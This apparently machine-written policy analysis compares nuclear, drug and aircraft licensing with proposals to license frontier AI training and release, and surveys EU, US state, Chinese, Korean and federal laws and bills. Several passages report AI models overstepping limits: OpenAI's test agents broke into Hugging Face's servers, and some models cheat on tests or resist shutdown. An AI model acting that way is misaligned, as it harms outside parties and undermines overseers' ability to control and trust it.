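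However, a developer has also taken some of the risk by then. Suppose half of the expected harm of 4 comes from theft of the weights or an escape during testing, and would arise whether or not the developer released the model. A reviewer at the release gate can prevent only the other 2, so release looks worth 5 − 2 = +3, although the project as a whole is still worth −2. A training gate exists to prevent the harms that a release gate misses. This seems a better argument for an early gate than the money already spent.

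Bias is harder to measure. The strongest evidence for it is that OpenAI put its release schedule first when two employees warned about poor monitoring during tests. But a company would feel pressure to release on schedule even if training had cost nothing, because that pressure comes from expected sales and competition.

Delay also uses up a larger share of an AI model's commercial life than of a reactor's. Most US reactors already run for more than 40 years, so a six-month wait takes up about 1 per cent of a reactor's working life. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so an 11-week review of the earlier model could have used up its whole time as the company's newest product. A reviewer who wants to be fair to the developer will therefore be reluctant to ask for another test.

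Companies do withhold models they have paid for. OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra, which is the clearest evidence against the idea that spending settles the outcome. The company had another model to sell, though, and expected to reuse the base model, so it gave up much less than the owners of Shoreham did. Other unreleased models are weaker evidence. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack. Anthropic's staff use models that the public cannot, and a company that keeps a model for its own work has not written off the investment.

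No government has yet had to refuse a finished model under a licensing law. The nearest case is the US order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Officials acted against a company that had already spent its money, but lifted the order within three weeks, after complaints from executives whose firms wanted the models back. Anthropic had improved its safeguards by then, so the reversal may have been justified. The pressure came from customers, which suggests that a regulator would find it easier to refuse a model before anybody relies on it.

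An AI reviewer faces less pressure to approve than a nuclear one for two reasons. The Shoreham nuclear plant was of little use for anything except generating electricity, but the chips that trained a rejected model can train or run another. AI developers also have no captive electricity customers to bill for a failure, so their investors bear more of the loss. But when a developer reviews itself, the leaders who approved the spending also decide whether it was wasted, and no law bars them from considering the money already spent.

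### What a reactor licence assumes

Nuclear licensing's approach of agreeing on the criteria first and checking the result against them is attractive, but it depends on knowing the design. Regulators had detailed plans for Vogtle 3 when they approved it, before it was built, and a plant built to those plans would behave largely as the engineers had calculated. A training plan lists the data, compute and methods but does not describe what the model will do, so a developer can follow it exactly and end up with a model that cheats on its tests.

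The contrast is smaller for new types of reactor. In the 1950s the AEC defended its provisional permit partly by arguing that many features of a reactor "remain to be designed and demonstrated after construction is begun". That is much closer to an AI developer's position, and the AEC responded by making the first approval tentative and the second one full. The Lake Erie reactor is therefore a better model for AI licensing than Vogtle, but AI licensing would then also have the problem Douglas complained about.

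AI models also differ from reactors in the danger they pose during construction. Before the Lake Erie reactor ran, the unions expected economic harm, and they feared injuries only if the AEC later yielded to pressure. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still working on it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into another company's servers during a test. Requiring permission to train would be worth considering for that reason even if every later reviewer could resist pressure.

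A regulator could still use part of the Vogtle approach. It could not write 398 criteria for a model's internal workings, but it could require a developer to publish pass marks before a large training run, such as how often the model may exceed its instructions on a named test or how many attacks its safeguards must withstand. Any later change to those marks would then at least be visible. OpenAI published no pass mark for GPT-6.1 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra.

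Unlike a pressure test on a pipe, an AI test agreed before training can be out of date by the time training ends, because the model may recognise the test or have abilities that the test does not cover. The regulator would then need the power to add criteria after the developer had spent its money, and the developer would object that it had built what everyone agreed to.

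## How do drug and aircraft regulators divide approval into stages?

A nuclear company asks permission before it builds a plant and again before it runs it. Makers of drugs and aircraft go through more steps, several of which let the company proceed on a small scale to collect evidence for the next decision. Most proposals for licensing AI borrow from one of these industries.

### Testing a drug in people

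A company can invent a compound without asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before giving it to a person, the company needs to file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the results of laboratory and animal tests and a plan for the trial. The IND is legally a request for an exemption. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the current US rules, a drug with an IND in effect does not need the marketing approval that the law otherwise requires.

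Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), an investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, allowing the trial to start, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. In practice, the FDA's drug centre reviews every new application within those 30 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), so the absence of a hold means more than the agency's silence did under the 1938 law.

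If the FDA puts a hold on a proposed trial, nobody may receive the drug. If the trial has already begun, the company may not recruit anyone else, and patients normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA decides that stopping would endanger them, according to FDA's *IND Application Procedures Clinical Hold*. The FDA can impose a hold in the first phase if, for example, the trial poses an unreasonable and significant risk to participants or the investigators lack the right training. A partial hold stops only some trials, or lets the current ones continue while blocking the next. The FDA issues hundreds of hold letters a year, Pink Sheet reported. It can also terminate an IND, which requires the company to end its trials and recall unused supplies, but it normally has to propose this first and hear the company's response, according to eCFR.

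When the FDA was revising its rules, one commenter suggested that a hold should not take effect until the company had exhausted its appeals, except where patients' safety or rights were at stake. The FDA replied in its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that reviewers have little time to decide, and that a company can significantly change a study once it is running. A company can therefore start a study without the FDA's explicit consent but has to stop as soon as the FDA objects.

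Trials then proceed in three phases. The last column comes from an industry count of drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | People involved | What the company must show | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, and which doses people tolerate | 52 per cent |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Early evidence that it works, and its common side effects | 29 per cent |
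| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | That it works, and that its benefits outweigh its harms | 58 per cent |
| Marketing application | None, since reviewers study the results | The whole case, including how the company makes and labels the drug | 91 per cent |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives about 8 per cent, so roughly eleven of every twelve drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Staging limits how many people take the drugs that fail. Suppose the three phases enrol 50, 300 and 3,000 people per drug. Of 100 drugs, 52 reach Phase 2 and 15 reach Phase 3, so the trials enrol 100 × 50 + 52 × 300 + 15 × 3,000 = 65,600 people. Putting every drug straight into a Phase 3 trial would enrol 300,000.

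A company can test a new drug on a few dozen volunteers if the FDA does not object, but it cannot sell the drug, which millions of people might take, until the FDA explicitly approves it. The FDA usually takes six to ten months to decide, and the company must wait even if it takes longer.

Some of a drug's risks may still be undiscovered when it is approved. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range (3 divided by the number of patients). The FDA therefore keeps collecting safety reports after a drug goes on sale.

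The failure rate is a good reason for the FDA to doubt each new drug, but it is weak evidence about AI. Many drugs fail because they don't work, which patients can't easily judge. People who buy access to an AI model find out fairly quickly whether it is useful, so an AI regulator would mainly assess whether the model is dangerous. Nobody knows what share of frontier models would fail such a review.

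### Thalidomide

The FDA now controls drug trials, but the 1938 law required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it and largely left them to test it as they liked.

Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took for morning sickness around 1960. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. An American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had 60 days to object. Each time she found the application incomplete, the 60 days restarted. The company withdrew the application in March 1962, after doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to the defects.

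Americans took thalidomide even though the release gate kept it off the market. The law allowed companies to send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational use" without telling the FDA. Richardson-Merrell distributed more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Many patients didn't know the drug was unapproved, and many doctors kept poor records, which made it hard to trace who had taken it. *Certified Safe* puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17, some to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad.

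Congress responded in October 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments. They gave the FDA 180 days to consider an application and required companies to prove in trials that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also required investigators to get patients' consent, with some exceptions. The IND originated in the FDA's new rules, which required a company to file its plans before it gave a new drug to anyone.

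People on both sides of the argument about training gates can cite this history. It supports METR's point that a gate before sale does not protect people the product reaches before it is sold. But the government put the new gate before the first human trial, so chemists remained free to make new sedatives.

It also shows how a company can use testing to distribute a product. An AI developer could do something similar by calling a wide rollout a preview or a trial. Nobody suggests that Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos was a ruse, but legislators who required approval for "release" would have to decide whether it counted. The FDA addresses this problem by regulating trials as well, with lighter rules for small ones.

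### Certificates for a design, a factory and each aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides approval differently, because an airline buys many copies of one design. A manufacturer needs four kinds of certificate.

An aircraft manufacturer first needs an experimental certificate from the FAA, which lets it fly a prototype. The manufacturer explains the purpose of the flights and where they will take place. The FAA sets limits, which normally keep the aircraft away from densely populated areas until test pilots have shown that they can control it. The manufacturer may not carry paying passengers on these flights.

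A type certificate approves the design. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a certification basis, which lists the requirements the design must satisfy, and then on the tests that will show it does. The requirements can be very specific. *Certified Safe* quotes one that requires twin-engined airliners to be capable of a climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once they are 400 feet above the take-off surface, and another that requires emergency lights to last at least ten minutes. If a design has novel features that the standard rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions. The Airbus A380, which has two full passenger decks, needed 32, including one for the stairs. FAA pilots repeat some of the test flights.

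To get a production certificate for its factory, the manufacturer has to show that its quality controls will reproduce the approved design every time. Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

An accident in January 2024 shows why the FAA approves an aircraft design separately from the aircraft built to it. A panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737-9 MAX in flight because the factory had left out four bolts that the design required. The FAA grounded aircraft of that model until airlines had inspected them.

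*Certified Safe* cites aviation's safety record as a reason to copy the FAA, with only two deaths on US commercial flights between 2010 and the paper's publication in 2024. That figure is out of date, since a collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, though the record remains very good. The bigger problem is that the figure counts only US flights, so it leaves out the 346 people who died in two FAA-certified aircraft flown by foreign airlines.

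### What delegated review missed on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied for an amended type certificate, so the review concentrated on what had changed.

The largest change was the engines, which were bigger and sat further forward on the wings. In some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the tail to push the nose back down. Early in development, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It could activate repeatedly, and it relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

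The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to make many findings on its behalf. It delegated much of the MAX review to Boeing, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Some FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the software more powerful than in its original design. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. *Certified Safe* notes that Boeing had also obtained an exemption from a requirement on crew alerts in 2014.

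A faulty sensor made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the pilots could not recover. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing paid over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Congress later required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on the agency's behalf. The FAA also went back to issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself.

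Deception explains only part of what went wrong. Nobody at the FAA reviewed MCAS as a whole after Boeing expanded it, because the process treated the aircraft as a variation on a familiar one and its parts as separate tasks. An AI model that gains new tools after approval raises the same problem, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI added always-on agents. An examiner who checked only for changes to the weights would have missed the new agents.

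### Is pretraining more like making a compound or testing it?

The table sets each stage beside the part of a model's life that it most resembles.

| Stage in drugs or aviation | What the regulator decides | Nearest step for an AI model | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a compound | Nothing | Pretraining | A thief who copies the weights has the finished product |
| IND and Phase 1 | Whether the risk to a few volunteers is reasonable | First use by staff | Outsiders whom the model harms never volunteered |
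| Phases 2 and 3 | Whether larger trials can go ahead | Wider internal use, then limited release | One user can harm many people |
| Marketing approval | Whether benefits outweigh harms for a stated use | Hosted release | A general-purpose model has no single stated use |
| Experimental certificate | Whether test flights can take place safely | RL phase and testing with tools | A network may be harder to close off than a stretch of desert |
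| Type certificate | Whether the design meets every listed requirement | Review of the model and its safeguards | No agreed list of requirements exists |
| Production certificate | Whether the factory can reproduce the design | Checks on data centres | Copies of a model are exact |
| Airworthiness certificate | Whether this aircraft is fit to fly | Checks on a particular deployment | Deployments are numerous and change constantly |

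Neither industry offers a close parallel to weight release, since nobody can copy a pill or an airliner for nothing.

In terms of human exposure, pretraining resembles the chemistry stage of drug development, because the model predicts text and has no users or tools. A regulator that closely followed the FDA's approach would let developers pretrain without permission and would step in before the model first affected anything outside the laboratory.

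But an experimental drug stays in the laboratory, and someone who stole a sample would still have to work out how to make it in quantity. Governments also restrict some laboratory work, such as research on dangerous pathogens. Whether developers should be as free to pretrain models as chemists are to make experimental drugs, or as restricted as pathogen laboratories, therefore depends on how dangerous the finished model is likely to be. Developers are poor at predicting this, so the analogy doesn't settle the disagreement about training gates.

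The RL phase is easier to place. The experimental certificate is a better guide to it than a first human drug trial because it limits where a test can take place to protect people on the ground. The RL phase resembles a human trial in that a model that runs code and uses tools can affect other people. But Hugging Face, unlike drug trial volunteers, had not agreed to a risk that someone had explained to it, so the FDA's review of risk to participants would miss most of the danger. OpenAI's rule that research models work without live internet access also limits where a test can have effects.

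A drug is also the same molecule in Phase 3 as in Phase 1, so each phase adds evidence about the same product. A model in training changes with every update, so a safety result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next. Drug trial phases fit a finished model better, because the developer can keep it unchanged while gradually widening access.

### What counts as a design or a copy?

Copies of a model's weights are identical, so one copy can't have a defect that the others lack, like the missing bolts. *Certified Safe* keeps the production certificate but applies it to data centres. A regulator could certify each site for models up to a given level of capability, depending on which attackers the site can withstand. A site that can stop ordinary criminals might not qualify for a model that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. The certificate would then protect against theft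 more than against faulty manufacture.

Identical weights can behave differently, as OpenAI found when it ran the July model with ChatGPT's instructions and software. If the design is only the weights, a regulator would approve something nobody uses by itself. If it also includes the instructions, tools and filters, the developer changes the design every few days. *Certified Safe* proposes regulating the model but not the applications other companies build on it. It also proposes a deployment card that lists the conditions under which the model may run and makes any other deployment illegal. That puts part of the design's definition in the licence, which seems sensible, though somebody still has to write conditions broad enough for a general-purpose product.

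Fine-tuning raises the question of when a modified product becomes a new one. Aviation regulators require an amended certificate for a significant change, and a company that alters someone else's aircraft needs a supplemental certificate. A drug company needs further evidence to market a drug for a new use, but doctors may already prescribe it for that use.

*Certified Safe* would treat changes before approval more strictly than changes after it. A developer that fine-tunes a model during the final review would have to repeat a large, representative sample of the earlier tests, unless it asked for a narrower licence that didn't require changing the model. After release, a developer that fine-tunes a model to fix a safety problem would notify the regulator and repeat some tests while the model stays online. The lighter rule makes it easier to repair flaws quickly, but safety fixes can also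 go wrong, as with the software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, which was itself added as a correction.

A regulator would do better to ask what the changed version of a model can now do or reach than to count how much of the model has changed. MCAS was a small part of an airliner, and a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The developer of a hosted model could apply the same test to customers' fine-tuned versions. Once the weights are public, the people who alter them may be anonymous, so there may be no identifiable applicant for a supplemental certificate.

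### An aviation authority for AI

*Certified Safe* follows aircraft certification closely, but adds a strict approval step before training that has no exact counterpart in aviation. The developer would apply for a training authorisation by submitting the model's design, the amount of compute, its safety measures and the sites it will use. It would also predict the model's scores at various checkpoints, with a margin of error for each.

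The regulator would then compare the checkpoints with the forecasts. If a model performed outside the margin, the developer would have to revise its forecasts and might have to strengthen its security. The regulator could force a pause if a model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. Developers would have a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating a model's ability would mean paying for security they don't need, while underestimating it would risk a pause.

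While the model trains, the regulator and the developer would write the list of requirements for release. This saves time and lets them respond to what they see. If they found that a checkpoint could browse the internet by itself, for example, the regulator could add a special condition that it obey the files websites use to restrict automated visitors. The drawback is that the developer has spent much of its money before it knows what it must prove, a problem that combined nuclear licences are meant to avoid.

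After training, the developer would run the agreed tests, and the regulator would have full access to the model so that it could repeat a sample. Among the obstacles to its scheme, *Certified Safe* classes writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them as "deep" challenges that need significant further work. Aviation regulators built up their rules over a century of flight, often after fatal crashes. An AI regulator would have to write its list with far less experience and, if it hopes to prevent catastrophes, before the worst accidents have happened.

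In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms, whereas a drug trial can estimate how often patients fall ill. The risks can spread beyond the people who use a model, and several companies may share responsibility for building and deploying it. Carpenter and Ezell thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI rules and by improving tests, so they left open the possibility of drug-style approval later.

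Carpenter and Ezell also saw approval as a way to get companies to do more testing, because a regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would collect for itself. But they worried that an industry with too many firms could become unmanageable. *Certified Safe* answers that only a few companies can afford frontier training, but it also cites a projection that the cost of matching the abilities of a model at its 10^26 FLOP threshold would fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the regulator keeps the threshold fixed, it will face more applicants and still miss dangerous models that need less compute. Raising the threshold would reduce the workload but miss even more of those models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would already fall below the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

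### Anthropic's appeal to aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued in June 2026 that frontier models, like aircraft, should go through technical testing, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail to meet high safety standards. Until then Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency laws, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* points out. Amodei explained the change by saying that the risks had become definite enough to test for, and his main evidence was Mythos and its hacking ability.

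Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish risk reports at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models.

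Anthropic's proposal is much looser than aircraft certification. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has approved it, but under the proposal a developer could normally release a model without the agency's consent. In one version, the agency could act only if it found one of four violations, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use, though it might have to persuade a court first. The proposal is closer to a clinical hold, in which the company proceeds unless the regulator objects, but the developer would not have to wait 30 days before proceeding, and the agency's objection would not take effect immediately.

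Anthropic offers these as options that lawmakers could tighten later, and its argument for restraint is reasonable. An agency with broad discretion could favour some companies or punish others for political reasons, so it should have to rely on the published evaluations and treat equally capable models alike. But the agency would depend on evaluators who mostly don't exist yet, as Anthropic acknowledges.

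The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposal OpenAI had published eight days earlier. The proposal describes how federal law should override state law in far more detail than it describes the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would need. The institute notes that Anthropic's version would at least let the government block a model, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one.

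Anthropic's June proposal would not have required anyone to approve a training run, though its risk reports would have covered models used only internally if they were substantially riskier than the company's public ones. Amodei thought that the most powerful systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials, and that stricter rules could wait until then. By the end of November he wanted the government to be able to block training runs.

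He also wants the FDA to move faster. A typical drug spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, he notes, and AI may soon produce more candidates than the agency can handle. An AI model reviewed on the FDA's timetable would be obsolete by the time it was approved. Even the FDA's 30-day wait would take up more than a third of the 11 weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reviewing models quickly takes expert staff. The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 people, according to *Certified Safe*, while only about 5 per cent of people with doctorates in AI work in government. Proposed remedies include fees paid by developers, academic consultants, and automated tests borrowed from the more trusted companies. Borrowing tests is a form of delegation. An AI agency might delegate more than the FAA did when it reviewed the MAX, and have fewer experts of its own to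 notice when a company had changed something important.

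## What do AI laws and bills require, and at which stage?

The AI laws now in force mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and describe a model when they release it. No country certifies frontier models as the FAA certifies aircraft. Two American attempts to regulate training runs failed when a governor vetoed one and a president rescinded the other. Congress is considering stronger proposals, but most would let the government act only at release or in an emergency.

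### The European Union's two-week clock

The EU's AI Act has the clearest example of a duty that can fall due before training starts. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in most American laws and bills. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

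Suppose a company plans a 100-day training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a steady rate. The model would pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold on the fourth day, but the company would know this well before training starts because it has to reserve the chips. The Act's preamble makes this point, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines tell providers to estimate their compute before the large pretraining run begins. The two-week notification period therefore starts when the company knows it will pass the threshold. If it settled its plan 30 days before training, it would have to notify at least 16 days before training begins, rather than by the eighteenth day of the run.

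The notice can be short. Article 52 requires the information that shows the model meets the threshold, and lets the provider argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The provider does not have to wait for a reply, so it could send the notice and start training on the same day.

It is less clear whether the Act covers models that a company never releases. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, a developer would not have to give notice of a research model like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The preamble suggests otherwise. It exempts some purely internal uses of models but adds that models with systemic risk should always carry the relevant obligations. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't create duties, so a company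 that trained a model only for its own staff would have a good argument that it need not give notice.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of models on the market up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask them to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU AI Act does not let it forbid a training run.

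### Transparency laws in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

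SB 53 also covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. But they don't have to announce a training run, and no official can hold up a run or a release. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

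Ziosi (2026) defends this restraint in *Trust but Verify*. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed, so SB 53 makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. The argument is reasonable, but much of the best evidence of 2026 came from company posts and from investigators the companies had invited in, so it is hard to tell how much the law has added. Ziosi also thinks California will need stronger evaluators, fuller incident reports and a way to deal with AI that automates its own development.

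New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the developer would have been the first to judge its own model's risk. Amendments negotiated by the governor replaced that ban with duties close to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident.

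Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported. None of the three requires permission before training.

### China and South Korea

China strictly controls public release. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies wait for the authorities to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like an approval. The assessment focuses heavily on political and other forbidden content, and mostly addresses different dangers from the ones that worry METR or Anthropic. The Measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so under them a company can train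 any model it does not release there.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Developers whose models used at least 10^26 FLOP and meet some further conditions must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, which in principle includes training, and send the results to the science ministry. The minister can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company that has submitted its results does not need permission to proceed. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

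### Two attempts to reach the training run

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, came closest to a general US requirement to notify the government before training a model. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing or intending to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the Commerce Department about planned training, its physical and digital security, who held the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do harm. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

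A draft Commerce Department rule from September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter any such training they planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce never finished the rule. President Trump rescinded the order soon after he returned to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

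California's SB 1047 would have required more than notice. Before starting to train a model that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol that covered testing and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send it to the attorney general. It could then have started training without official approval if it judged that it had met the law, but the attorney general could later have disputed that judgement in court.

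Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that selecting models by cost and size could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. Evidence from 2026 partly supports him, since most of the models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. His objection is much weaker against the bill's duties, because a theft precaution or an off switch is useful whatever the threshold.

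Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, concerns government access to models before release. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order and use powers that Congress has already granted, but he cannot create a licensing system on his own. The government relied on export controls when it suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, also in June 2026.

### What a notice before training would contain

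These failed instruments, together with the EU's rule and the application proposed in *Certified Safe*, give a fair idea of a useful notice.

| Item | Precedent | What an authority could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Planned compute and how the developer calculated it | EU AI Act | Decide whether the rules apply |
| Planned training over the next six months | Draft rule under Order 14110 | Schedule inspectors and evaluators |
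| Security of the cluster and the weights | Order 14110, SB 1047 | Test it before there is anything to steal |
| Safety test results from existing models | Order 14110 | Judge how close the next model may be to a danger |
| Shutdown method and conditions for using it | SB 1047 | Ask for a drill |
| Predicted scores at each checkpoint | *Certified Safe* | Compare them with the results during the run |

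Reporting the first two items would take a developer almost no extra work, because it needs them for its own planning. The others could reveal trade secrets, and a government file describing every laboratory's security would be a target for theft. An authority that received all six would know much more than any regulator does now, but still little about what the finished model will do.

A notice is useful even if the authority cannot refuse permission. The authority could arrange access for evaluators, warn the developer about a known security flaw, or notice that three companies plan large runs in the same month. If a model later caused harm, a court could compare what the developer did with what it had promised. But an authority alarmed by a notice could only ask the company to reconsider.

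### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first published its contents in June 2026 as part of a much larger draft. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists it as pending there.

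The text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run together with any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial change. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by moving compute into later phases, as a limit on pretraining alone would allow.

Obligations grow with the size of the company. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, large frontier developers would publish a risk framework, undergo an annual independent audit, and publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license, would also continually assess the very largest developers. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) adds that Congress's auditors would report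 annually on whether these bodies stay independent of the AI industry, evidently because the sponsors foresaw the problem of examiners depending for income on the companies they examine.

None of these duties requires the government's consent. But section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is "present or impending".

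According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final one could last up to 90 days, with renewals. A company that defied an order could face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million over 90 days for a single continuing violation. That is close to the cost of a very large training run, so the penalty would matter even to a rich company. Wilful violators could also go to prison for up to ten years.

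The secretary might be able to use this power before a run starts, since "development" covers training and "impending" might stretch to a run that will begin next week. But the required finding would be difficult to support, because the secretary would have to argue from the model's predecessor or the state of the company's security. The argument might succeed if a foreign intelligence service were known to be inside the cluster. A general worry that the next model could be too capable would probably fail in court. Section 8 is better suited to stopping a run after a checkpoint has raised concerns.

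The June draft of the bill would also preempt some state laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) explains that the draft would override state laws on how developers build models, which covers what a developer does before deployment, but would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. Under the draft, a state could not revive SB 1047's pre-training duties during those three years, or for longer if Congress renewed the provision.

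### Other bills, and who can pass them

The Senate negotiators have not published the text of their bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, based on Reuters' conversations with aides and others involved. Developers would have a duty of care: they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As described, this power applies only to release, so it would not cover a model that a developer kept for its own use. The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

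Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed stricter conditions for release in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer could not deploy such a model without complying with the programme, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The department could demand code, training data and weights during development, but the prohibition would apply to deployment.

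The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop development before the rules are written. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government has set up an agency to protect the public. The pause would stop training runs without requiring anyone to assess them individually.

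The ban is harder to apply than the pause. Its criteria for superintelligence include whether a model can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these were enough, the ban would cover existing models, since AI has sped up Anthropic's research and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer might not know whether the ban applied until it had trained the model and tried to switch it off.

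Several members of Congress plan narrower bills. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna wants to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, will enter the House in January and wants independently verified safety standards.

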